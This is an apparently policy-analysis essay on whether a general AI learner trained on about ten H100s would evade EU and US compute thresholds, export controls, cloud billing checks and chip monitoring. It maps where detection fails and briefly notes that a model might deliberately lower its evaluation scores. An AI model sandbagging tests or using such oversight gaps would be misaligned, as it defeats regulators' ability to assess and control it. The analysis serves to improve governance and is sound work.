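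Gundlach and colleagues next trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at a fairly high error to 29-fold at a lower one. If the trend continued to 1.3e22 FLOP, which they took as the scale of notable models in 2023, switching from the LSTM to an early Transformer would give a 352-fold gain. Better balancing of model size against data would contribute a further factor of 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The three factors multiply to about 3,360, and the first two account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. At 1e16 FLOP, by contrast, they put a decade of algorithmic progress at perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to better hardware.

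The large figures are uncertain because they depend on extrapolating from LSTM runs that used less than 1e17 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues extended those results across about five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation Ho called heroic. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a small error in the LSTM's trend would change the totals considerably.

The reference run isn't small by this study's standards, since its 2e22 FLOP is slightly more than the 2023 scale at which the Transformer shows a very large advantage. The results are a bigger problem for the catch-up calculation, because developers now design their improvements for runs thousands of times larger, and some of the benefit may disappear at 2e22 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, the most effective innovations in DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model well known for its efficiency, work best at scale.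 The model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, about 200 times as many as the reference run would take on H100s.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes two ways that algorithms and compute might combine. In the usual model, capability is *C* = *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, so doubling *A* doubles capability at any scale. In an extreme alternative, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, so once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms add no capability unless compute also increases. If the second model were accurate, a small team with little compute would gain very little from even the best algorithms.

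Another explanation in the same paper is that researchers found algorithms suited to large runs because they were building ever larger models. Researchers with ten chips might look for different improvements and find them. This conjecture is reasonable, but no experiment has tested it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes more cautiously that the importance of scale is weak evidence against using past progress to predict future progress at all.

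Byrnes also doubts the fast estimates, even though he expects general AI to need little compute. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that better learning algorithms, apart from the Transformer itself, have made training less than ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checked this against nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, compared with $73 for nanochat, a 600-fold saving. Byrnes suggests that this saving could come from multiplying a factor of 8 from better data, 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering. He wrote the post quickly and says he has no experience of training language models.

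Patel and Han (2026) later tested the role of data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They chose a representative open model design and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained the designs on the datasets in different combinations, using up to 1e19 FLOP per run. Better data gave a gain of a factor of 12, and better designs gave a factor of 3.7. Measured together, the improvements came to 1.57 times a year. At that rate, the 25,000-fold gain would take over 22 years. Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to capture gains that appear only at scale.

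Byrnes's proposed algorithm would learn without human text, so better text datasets wouldn't help it. His argument therefore doesn't rely on steady progress. He thinks developers soon get close to the best a method can do. If so, a new method would reach nearly its full ability soon after its discovery, with little warning. He cites the Transformer's slow improvement in support, but accepts that one comparison of this kind is only modest evidence.

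The Transformer is also an awkward precedent for Byrnes's argument. It was the largest single improvement that Gundlach and colleagues identified, but its advantage was modest in small training runs, and Byrnes needs a method that beats today's language models a thousandfold on about ten chips.

### What small learners can do

The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung introduced in *Less is More* (2025), has 7 million parameters and works by repeatedly revising a draft answer. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, two sets of coloured-grid puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. Several language models with thousands of times as many parameters scored lower at the time, though the best language models have since scored far higher.

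Training took about three days on four H100s, or 2% of the chip time in the reference run. But the model can only solve the kind of puzzle it was built for. It can't hold a conversation or use knowledge about the world, and its training included the worked examples that come with each test puzzle. The result is good evidence that a clever design can replace a lot of scale on a narrow task. It is much weaker evidence about general ability, which requires one system to handle tasks its designers never considered.

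DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, handles a wider range of tasks. With the same settings, it learned more than 150, including video games and the control of simulated robots. The algorithm learns a model of how its surroundings behave, uses it to predict the results of different actions, and trains on those predictions. It was the first to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* without human examples or a hand-made sequence of lessons. Each agent trained on a single A100, for about nine days in the case of *Minecraft*. Even at the chip's full speed, nine days of training comes to about 2.4e20 FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the reference run.

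DreamerV3 still needed far more experience than a person does. Its *Minecraft* training lasted 100 million steps, equivalent to 58 days of continuous play, while a practised player can find a diamond within an hour. The comparison is a little unfair because human players already know what tools and caves are, but a general learner would also need to carry knowledge between tasks. Hafner and colleagues used the same algorithm on all 150 tasks but trained a new agent for each one.

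These systems learn efficiently, but they don't keep learning through a lifetime of varied tasks. Standard neural networks have trouble doing so. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this by giving a network a long series of tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. As the network gradually lost its ability to learn, its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler method would achieve. They largely prevented this by continually resetting a small number of the network's least-used units.

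Forgetting is a separate problem. A network that learns something new often overwrites what it learned before, and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) reports that attempts to add continual learning to language models have damaged what the models learned in their original training. A team that started from an open-weight model would have to solve this problem too, or its system would lose the general knowledge that made the model worth using.

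Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood made progress on continual learning that needs little compute in *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (2024). Most reinforcement-learning systems store their past experience and go over it many times. Their agents instead learn from each moment once and then discard it, which saves memory and computation. The agents learned about as efficiently as several standard methods on simulated robots and Atari games. But they still fell well short of people, and they learned one task at a time.

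None of these projects combined broad knowledge with efficient learning that continues over a long series of different tasks. Each solved part of the problem in a setting where the other parts didn't arise. If these abilities are easy to combine, a learner with all of them could be close, but nobody has yet built a working system that shows they are.

### Large models in unfamiliar games

Meanwhile, large models have improved quickly at working out unfamiliar tasks, which supporters of small learners often say large models can't do. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this ability with simple games that the AI system has never seen. The system gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with human players, who can complete all the games.

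At the release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, about 0.5%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model remembers. The 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with earlier scores, but the 99.9% suggests that much of the remaining difficulty was in keeping track of events.

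These results weaken the claim that large language models can only repeat what humans have already written. A model that works out an unfamiliar game in a limited number of moves is learning the game efficiently. But it does so after an enormous amount of pre-training, and it stores what it learns in its working text without changing its parameters. Once that text is gone, the model has nothing from the game to use a month later. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test learning over such long periods, and its games are far simpler than running a company, which is Byrnes's standard for general AI.

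Some supporters of learning from experience are also raising large sums. David Silver, who wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* with Sutton, left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to build such learners. The *Financial Times* reported in early 2026 that the company was seeking about $1 billion from investors. Some of that would go on salaries, but a company that planned to train on ten chips would hardly need so much. Carmack's Keen Technologies is a better example of a small project. It announced $20 million in funding in 2022, which would still pay for several hundred runs the size of the reference run.

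### The dispute over an undiscovered algorithm

Cotra's objection, that somebody would already have built such a system, has a broader form. People rarely overlook a very lucrative invention for years and then achieve it all at once. They usually find a worse version first, sell it and improve it. Byrnes agrees that exceptions are rare, but points to wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, all of which could have appeared years earlier.

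Suitcase wheels are a weak comparison because hardly anyone was looking for them, while thousands of people are trying to improve AI. The falling price of hardware gives Byrnes a better reply. At the rental prices used for the reference run, a run of 1e23 FLOP, his upper bound for a human lifetime of brain activity, costs about $140,000 to $210,000. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, the same run would have cost $8 million to $12 million ten years ago. Small groups have been able to test learning algorithms at this scale for only a few years, so their failure to find one that works so far doesn't prove much.

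Critics of Byrnes also point to several newer architectures, such as Mamba and RWKV, that perform about as well as the Transformer but not much better. This could mean that all learning methods run into the same limit and only scale helps, or equally that these designs are too similar to the Transformer to escape its limits. Byrnes prefers the second explanation, citing the brain, although some neuroscientists think current neural networks already capture much of what the cortex does.

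Others expect large models to reach general AI first. Developers of these models benefit from better algorithms and from more and cheaper hardware. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that "effective compute" grows tenfold each year, rounded down from the product of 1.5-fold growth in computing per dollar, 2.5-fold growth in spending and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. A small team with a fixed budget would gain only from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. Byrnes has guessed that superintelligence is probably 5 to 25 years away, which would give large developers plenty of time to get there first.

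Byrnes's prediction that language models will never reach general AI is harder to defend now that large models have done well on tests such as ARC-AGI-3. But no model has yet built a billion-dollar company by itself, so the prediction hasn't failed. One of his readers pointed out that many people expect general AI soon because of the success of language models. If these models can't lead to general AI, much of the reason for expecting it within a decade disappears, and an algorithm that neuroscientists have sought for decades could easily take decades more.

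The remaining objection is that AI systems will discover the new algorithm themselves. AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments, and the models may eventually do most of the research. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines ways that a shortage of training data could stop AI research from speeding itself up, and concludes that a shortage would probably only slow the acceleration. Ho is more sceptical because better algorithms are linked to larger training runs, but he doesn't rule out a rapid acceleration.

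Byrnes expects language models to help researchers much as search engines and programming libraries do, without making the discovery themselves. He adds that he wouldn't mind being wrong about this, since the world would have to deal with the same powerful algorithm, which needs little compute, whoever found it. The eventual effects would be the same, but who found the algorithm would determine who had it first. If a large developer's AI systems made the discovery, that company could run the algorithm on hundreds of thousands of chips before any small team learned how it worked.

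## Would training-compute thresholds apply to such a system?

A team that trained a general learner with 2e22 FLOP would stay far below the compute thresholds in European and American law. Ten H100s perform about 1.3e23 FLOP in a year of continuous training, so a team using them could train the system for decades before reaching the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it applies | Multiple of the reference run | Time to reach it on ten H100s |
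|---|---|---|---|
| 1e26 | New York's RAISE Act, California's SB 53, the proposed FRONTIER Act | 5,000 | 790 years |
| 1e25 | EU presumption of systemic risk | 500 | 79 years |
| 1e24 | Hypothetical lower threshold | 50 | 8 years |
| 1e23 | EU guideline for identifying general-purpose models | 5 | 9.5 months |
| 1e22 | Earlier draft of the same EU guideline | 0.5 | 29 days |

If New York lowered its compute threshold, the team would take on only the lighter reporting duties. The state's revenue test would still exclude it from the heaviest duties, since a team that can train its system for about $40,000 may have no revenue.

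The 1e23 figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act but don't bind the courts. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 1e23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A system that can run a company would have to use language, so it would meet the second condition. An early version that had learned only to play games or control robots would not meet it, even if the same algorithm could learn language later.

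The Commission had proposed a threshold of 1e22 in a working paper, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The reference run would have exceeded it. The Commission raised the threshold because the smaller models it had looked at came from non-commercial groups, such as university laboratories, and it did not consider them representative of what the Act should cover. In the small-compute scenario, however, a university laboratory is one of the more likely places for general AI to appear.

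The guideline allows exceptions, so a model below 1e23 still counts as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which a general AI could do by definition. But developers of general-purpose models only have to provide technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Those who release a model free under an open-source licence don't have to provide the documentation. Developers must evaluate a model and reduce its risks only if it poses systemic risk.

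The Act's definition of systemic risk is broader than the 1e25 threshold. It covers any general-purpose model whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and high training compute only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities. A system that outperformed the leading models would therefore meet the definition however little compute it used. But under the Commission's current rules, only a compute figure triggers the duty to notify the Commission, so the team could have such a system without having to report it.

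### Counting compute when training never ends

Applying a threshold requires deciding when training starts and stops. The Commission treats a model's "lifecycle" as starting with its large pre-training run, which it distinguishes from earlier experiments and later fine-tuning. A continual learner may have no such run, because it could learn the same way in its fifth year as in its first hour.

The end of the count is harder to define. A recital of the AI Act refers to computing used to improve a model "prior to deployment", which suggests the count stops at release. But the European Commission wants developers to include any computing that directly updates a model's parameters, which would cover learning in use, and to keep monitoring the total throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release.

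Even so, learning may be difficult to separate from use, because a continual learner may use the same operations to do a job and to learn from it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a threshold that included the compute used to run a model would depend on how people used the model as well as on the model itself. Two identical learners could end up on opposite sides of the threshold because one customer gave its learner more work.

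The total also depends on how a regulator treats copies. Suppose a company deploys many copies of the reference run's learner, each learning at human speed. At 2e13 FLOP/s, one copy performs about 6e20 FLOP a year, so about 16,000 copies would perform 1e25 FLOP in a year. Running them would take only about 800 H100s. The company would cross the EU threshold within a year of releasing a successful product if the regulator adds the copies together, but no copy would ever come close to it if each counts as a separate model.

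The Commission requires a developer that combines the parameters of several models to count the computing that trained all of them. Copies that regularly averaged their parameters would therefore share one large total. If the copies instead shared what they had learned by producing training examples for one another, the developer would count the computing that generated any private examples, but not the computing that had trained the copies that produced them. Two companies could therefore report very different figures for equally capable systems.

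Whether a threshold applies also depends on the type of operation it counts. The EU threshold counts floating-point operations, while President Biden's revoked executive order counted integer operations too. Heim and Koessler recommended the broader term because training methods might change. A learner built from the logical operations and lookup tables that Byrnes has in mind might perform few floating-point operations.

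The state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's, use a different formula, which adds the compute for any later material modification by the developer to the compute for the original training run. This works for a company that updates its model in separate rounds of training, but it is less clear whether a day of ordinary learning is a "material modification". Each day's change might be trivial, though several years of them could turn a system that assists a clerk into one that can do an engineer's work.

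These ambiguities matter mainly for companies that deploy a learner widely. A team running a single system on ten chips would stay below 1e25 FLOP however its compute was counted.

### Adding continual learning to an open-weight model

In the open-weight version of the scenario, the published model's 5e24 FLOP and the small team's 2e22 add up to about half the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on the duties of a provider only if the modification significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 5e24 FLOP, a third is about 1.7e24 FLOP, or 83 times what the team used.

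If the team does not know and cannot estimate the original model's training compute, the limit for a model without systemic risk is instead a third of 1e23 FLOP, or about 3.3e22. Ten H100s would pass that after roughly 96 days. A team could therefore acquire legal duties for a modification that would have been exempt if the original developer had published its training figures.

The Commission chose a relative measure because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute for a larger model. That is reasonable for ordinary fine-tuning, but training compute is a poor measure of how much a new method has changed a system. Heim and Koessler report that improvements made after pre-training, which usually take little compute, can raise a model's abilities as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If continual learning were the one thing language models lacked, adding it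 with 0.4% more compute could make a much greater difference.

The one-third rule is only an indication, so the Commission could still decide that such a change made the team a provider. It would first have to find out about the change, and the original developer wouldn't be much help, since it may have published the model years before anyone invented the method.

Read literally, California's formula adds the compute a developer uses to modify a model to the compute from the original training run, even if someone else carried out that run. On that reading, a small team that modified a model trained with more than 1e26 FLOP could become a frontier developer after a few hours of training. If the original model was trained with 5e24 FLOP, the combined total would still be about 20 times below the threshold.

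### Testing a system that is still learning

Compute thresholds are often only the first step, followed by tests of what a model can do. Heim and Koessler describe problems with such tests that affect any model. Evaluators can't easily prove that a model lacks an ability, small changes in the wording of a question can alter the result, and a developer or the model itself may deliberately lower the model's score. But if a model's parameters are fixed, a careful test at release remains useful, because a year later the model will be much the same apart from any better tools and instructions people give it.

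A continual learner may fail a test because it hasn't studied the subject yet. If it could learn chemistry from textbooks in a month, it would be little reassurance that it failed a chemistry exam at release. An evaluator might learn more by giving it unfamiliar material and measuring how quickly it improves. To find out whether it could learn to make a weapon, though, the evaluator would have to teach it some of the dangerous material or guess from its progress in a harmless subject. Copies with different jobs would also learn different things, so a test of one might reveal little about another.

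Heim and Koessler recommend repeating tests periodically rather than after every minor change. The right interval for a continual learner depends on how fast it learns. The reference run accumulates experience at about 200 times human speed, so a system that continued at that rate would gain about 17 years of experience between monthly tests.

EU law already requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce those risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle, with thorough reviews at regular intervals and before important decisions. This suits a continual learner fairly well, provided the Commission knows the model exists and has classified it correctly.

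The AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. Some of these rules address systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 43, a provider needs a new assessment if this learning changes the system in a way that affects its compliance or intended purpose, unless the provider planned and documented the change in the initial assessment. Article 15 requires developers to limit feedback loops, in which a system learns from its own biased outputs.

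Those provisions make sense for a system with one job, such as a program that screens job applications and adjusts to new kinds of CV. The provider can predict roughly what the system will learn and set limits. For a general learner, an assessor would learn almost nothing from a plan that allowed it to learn any job, while a narrow plan would prevent the learning that made it valuable. The rules also depend on how people use a system, so they wouldn't apply to a general learner that its creators kept for a purpose the rules don't list.

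### Lowering the threshold

The simplest fix would be to set the threshold below 2e22 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median projection of 81 models above 1e26 FLOP by the end of 2028 and 165 above 1e25, so the number roughly doubles when the threshold falls by a factor of ten. The lower rows of the table assume this pattern continues, so they are rough extrapolations. The costs use the same rental prices as the reference run.

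| Threshold (FLOP) | Cost of a run at the threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e26 | $140 million to $210 million | 81 |
| 1e25 | $14 million to $21 million | 165 |
| 1e24 | $1.4 million to $2.1 million | about 340 |
| 1e23 | $140,000 to $210,000 | about 700 |
| 1e22 | $14,000 to $21,000 | about 1,400 |

The last three numbers are probably much too low. Far more organisations can spend $20,000 on training than $20 million, and the study by Mertens and colleagues alone covered 809 language models. These models would also be ordinary, judging by the European Commission's own examples. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight models, most with 600 million to 2.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and found that they had used about 4 to 33 times as much compute as the reference run.

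A threshold of 1e22 would thus cover many harmless models to catch one dangerous one. Heim and Koessler raised a similar concern about specialised biology models, which take about a hundredth as much computing as general ones. They doubted that a threshold covering so many developers would be workable.

How serious this is depends on what the threshold requires. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends compute thresholds for procedural duties such as registration, where covering too many models mainly creates some unnecessary paperwork. A short online form for every run above 1e22 might be tolerable. But the register would list the reference run among thousands of projects of similar size, and officials could not identify it from the compute figure alone. They would also need to ask about the training method or the results.

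Regulators could also wait and lower the threshold as methods improve. The AI Act requires the Commission to update the thresholds through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or hardware make this necessary. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that regulators run a broad set of tests and revise the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing than before.

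Revising the threshold could work if progress is steady. An ability that now requires 1e25 FLOP would require only 2e22 after 5.7 years if efficiency improved threefold each year, or after 2.7 years if it improved tenfold. Either would leave time for several revisions. But if a new algorithm produced the whole reduction at once, regulators would first learn that the threshold was too high from the system it was supposed to catch. The European Parliament and Council then have three months to object to a delegated act, and another team could finish its own reference run in two months.

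There are also reasons to raise thresholds. Heim and Koessler explain that better algorithms make a given amount of computing more dangerous, which favours a lower threshold, but also bring more small organisations within the threshold's scope, which favours a higher one. They also mention tying the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example at a tenth of that run's compute. Such a threshold would rise as large companies built bigger models, and move further from the reference run.

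A better measure in principle is "effective compute", which adjusts training compute for the quality of the algorithm. If the reference run matched a system that would have taken 5e26 FLOP with older methods, its effective compute would be 5e26 FLOP. But nobody could calculate this until the system had been built and tested. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using the measure for now, partly because researchers don't agree on how to define it.

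### Designating small models

The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk, whatever its training compute. Its *General FAQ* explains that this power is meant for dangerous models below the threshold. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It considers factors such as the model's size, training data, test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

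This is the most suitable existing power for the small-compute scenario, because it lets the Commission consider what a system can do. Its weakness is that officials need a reason to examine a system. A team that published its method, put its system on a public leaderboard or sold it to thousands of businesses would soon attract attention. An employee might also report the team, or other researchers might notice its work, but a team that kept its system secret could remain unknown until something went wrong.

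The Commission's powers over general-purpose models are also limited before a product reaches the EU market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. However, the Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A team that used its system only to trade with its own money might meet neither condition. Even if the Commission designates a model, the additional duties start only when it informs the developer.

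The Commission could close part of this gap in advance. Besides changing the compute threshold, it can use a delegated act to add benchmarks or other indicators. A high enough score on a set of difficult tests could then create a presumption of systemic risk and a duty to notify, regardless of compute. This would suit the reference run better than any compute figure, and it would give a law-abiding team a clear obligation without affecting thousands of ordinary small models. But it wouldn't stop a team that avoided the tests, and it would apply only after the system had become capable.

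### Can a first filter survive a change of algorithm?

Critics objected to compute thresholds well before anyone applied them to this scenario. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Sara Hooker, who led the research laboratory Cohere For AI, as calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

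Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) develops the case for policymakers. Better data, fine-tuning and new architectures can improve a model without a matching increase in training compute, and the harm a model does also depends on where people use it. Cohere, which sells language models and so has a commercial interest in the rules, gives examples of small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama-3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many parameters.

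That comparison exaggerates the difference in training compute, because Meta trained Llama on much more text. The usual estimate for a language model is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, or pieces of text. This gives roughly 7e23 FLOP for Llama, trained on about 15 trillion tokens, and 4e24 FLOP for Falcon, trained on about 3.5 trillion, a fivefold difference. The example is good evidence that thresholds can rank models wrongly, but it is far from showing that 2e22 FLOP could produce general AI.

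Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a crude measure of risk, so they would use it only as a first filter. They would then use capability tests to determine which safety measures a developer must take. They would also leave most AI law independent of compute, including liability, criminal law and rules for particular uses. Ansari similarly accepts thresholds as an initial screen but not as a complete system of regulation.

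The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. For today's language models, Heim and Koessler have the better practical argument, because a developer using a given algorithm can't greatly reduce training compute without making the model less capable.

The small-compute scenario changes the algorithm, which they assume stays the same. They acknowledge that compute would become less useful if something replaced deep learning, but they expect any such change to be gradual, while Byrnes expects it to be sudden. If he is right, adding capability tests doesn't help as long as only models above the compute threshold are tested. Testing can clear a harmless large model, but a dangerous small model would never be tested. To catch it, a regulator would need a second route that doesn't depend on compute, such as designation in the EU.

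Thresholds would still be of some use after a sudden change, because large developers would probably adopt the new algorithm too. A company that trained such a learner on 100,000 H100s, at the same 40% of full speed, would pass the EU's threshold in about three days and New York's in about a month. The rules could then apply to the largest and perhaps most capable versions of the system, but not to the small team that built the first one.

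## Would chip controls and data-centre monitoring detect it?

Chip controls don't rely on a developer adding up its own training compute, so in principle they could affect a team that stays below every threshold. But the reference run's ten H100s would fit in two standard servers.

### What US export controls cover

The US Commerce Department began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The main measure is total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800, compared with the main limit of 4,800 in the October 2023 rules.

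Those rules exempted most chips not designed or marketed for data centres, but still covered the fastest ones. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scores roughly 5,300, so Nvidia made a slower version for Chinese buyers. Customers in the United States could still buy the original in a shop.

The Commerce Department has since cleared nearly 880,000 chips for sale to China, enough for about 88,000 sets of ten. A government that allows exports on this scale can't rely on scarcity to stop a project as small as the reference run.

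Export rules have even less effect on chips that a team already owns. They don't cover purchases within the United States, and a licence to transfer a chip doesn't control what its owner later computes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls themselves provide no way to check who is using a chip after its sale, or whether it has gone on to a third country. The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres covers rented chips but targets Chinese developers, so it wouldn't affect a team in Toronto that rented ten H100s from a local company for two months.

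Chips that reported their location would close part of this gap. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required this feature in advanced chips exported by US companies. Barnett recommends that governments require it in all new AI chips, in a form that owners can't switch off and that stops a chip from working unless it can securely confirm its location. This would help officials trace a smuggled shipment. But the reference team's chips would report that they were in an office or a university laboratory, where such chips are common.

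### The chips already in private hands

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Many were older or weaker than the H100, but the reference run would need only one in every 400,000 of them.

Most of the world's AI computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which makes it easier to monitor, but the small-compute scenario depends on the chips outside them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. That would be enough for 10,000 to 100,000 sets of ten, and there are few formal records of where the chips went.

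Consumer hardware is more common still. Dunnmon, Narayan and colleagues, in *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference*, estimate that the United States has 70 to 80 million PCs and Macs with AI accelerators. Most of these are much weaker than a gaming PC with an RTX 4090, so the figure doesn't show how many people own a card that could train a general learner. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft treaty says an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. By that measure, ten H100s have the raw speed of 30 to 100 ordinary PCs.

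Policy may also increase the use of personal machines for AI. Dunnmon and colleagues want tax breaks and government purchasing rules that encourage companies to run their models on customers' own devices, partly because American data centres are short of electricity.

### What satellites and power meters can see

An H100 draws about 700 watts, so ten draw about 7 kilowatts, or perhaps 10 kilowatts with the rest of the servers and the cooling. That is about as much as a home charger for an electric car. A data centre with 300,000 of these chips would need about 210 megawatts for the chips alone.

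Scher and colleagues expect satellites to find sites with more than 10,000 H100s fairly easily, because such sites have large buildings, electrical substations and a lot of waste heat. The reference run uses a thousandth as many chips. Even training the language model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, roughly 15 times as much as the reference run.

Power data also can't show what a computer is working on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that climate simulations and financial modelling can look much like AI training, and that no published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise false alarms. A 10-kilowatt load would have far more innocent explanations, such as the ovens in a small bakery.

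### Chip registries and cloud providers

A registry could in principle list every chip by serial number, starting from the sales records of manufacturers and distributors, which show who first bought the hardware. But it would record only who owns the chips. MIRI describes 16 H100s as about the size of a well-funded university laboratory's cluster, so an entry for ten H100s would look ordinary.

A cloud provider knows more about its customers than a chip seller does. Its billing records already show which chips a customer uses, for how many hours and with what network connections. Some proposals would add identity checks like those banks carry out. President Biden's revoked executive order required such checks for foreign customers and set a reporting threshold of 1e20 operations per second for computing clusters. Ten H100s have a top speed of about 1e16 operations per second, one ten-thousandth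 of that threshold.

Another proposal would have providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning when the total reaches some fraction of a legal threshold. On H100s running at 40% of full speed, a training run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours. A warning at a tenth of that would come at 7 million chip-hours, 500 times what the reference run uses. A provider could instead set the warning at 10,000 chip-hours and catch the reference run after six weeks, but this would also flag every start-up that rented ten chips for that long, and someone would have to ask each one what it was doing.

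Software can help sort these customers. In tests on ten types of model, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power use and memory traffic. But the tests took place in cooperative settings, and a new learning algorithm might produce different signals. A continual learner also trains while it works, so a provider would learn little from distinguishing training from other uses. And because training is legal and common, the provider would still have to work out which of many small training jobs involved a general learner.

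Billing records cover only rented hardware. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of hardware and steering them to cloud services, which would leave some record of most small projects. It would also make universities and small companies dependent on a few large providers.

### Monitoring the chips themselves

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that governments could use to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. One layer relies on security features built into the chips, which would record the programs and data the chips process. Two others use separate equipment: network taps that sample the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of national intelligence agencies.

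Each layer would need to confirm that developers had described their computing accurately and followed the rules, and to rule out both undeclared work in known data centres and the existence of hidden ones. The layers are largely independent, so one might detect a violation that another missed.

This redundancy is valuable for the projects the scheme covers, which use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Baker and colleagues left out smaller projects because checking them would require more precise methods and more intrusion into people's own computers. They suggest that the on-chip features and network taps might also work for small-scale use of a frontier model. Sensors would work less well because a small job could fall within their margin of error, and a small project may involve too few people for whistleblowers or interviews to be reliable.

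Reporting by the chips themselves is the most promising technical method for detecting small-compute learners because it has no obvious minimum size. The H100 already has counters that track its operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, not to resist tampering. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

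Even a perfect FLOP counter wouldn't identify the reference run. Each of its ten chips performs 2e21 FLOP over 58 days, and so does any other H100 running at 40% of full speed for that long. To distinguish them, governments would need chips to report details of the programs they run, and somebody would have to recognise an unfamiliar algorithm as dangerous. Governments would be collecting information on the private work of everyone who used such a chip, mostly to find projects they didn't yet know how to recognise.

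### Inspections and informants

Inspectors can find out what is inside a building, but they need a reason to visit it. Two servers in a research department do not stand out the way a hall full of server racks and cooling equipment does. An inspector who found them would still need to examine the software or talk to the researchers to learn what the servers were being used for.

Scher and colleagues rate how useful various methods are for finding clusters of different sizes. The ratings below are for domestic authorities, who can use sales records and police powers.

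| Method | Very useful down to (H100s) | Somewhat useful down to (H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity monitoring | never | 10,000 |
| Satellite and aerial images | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Sales and supply-chain records | 1,000 | 16 |
| Inspections | 100 | 16 |
| Informants and interviews | 100 | 16 |
| Location tracking through chip software | never | 16 |
| Whistleblower programmes | never | 16 |
| Mandatory reporting by owners | 16 | 16 |
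| Sting operations and black-market monitoring | 16 | 16 |

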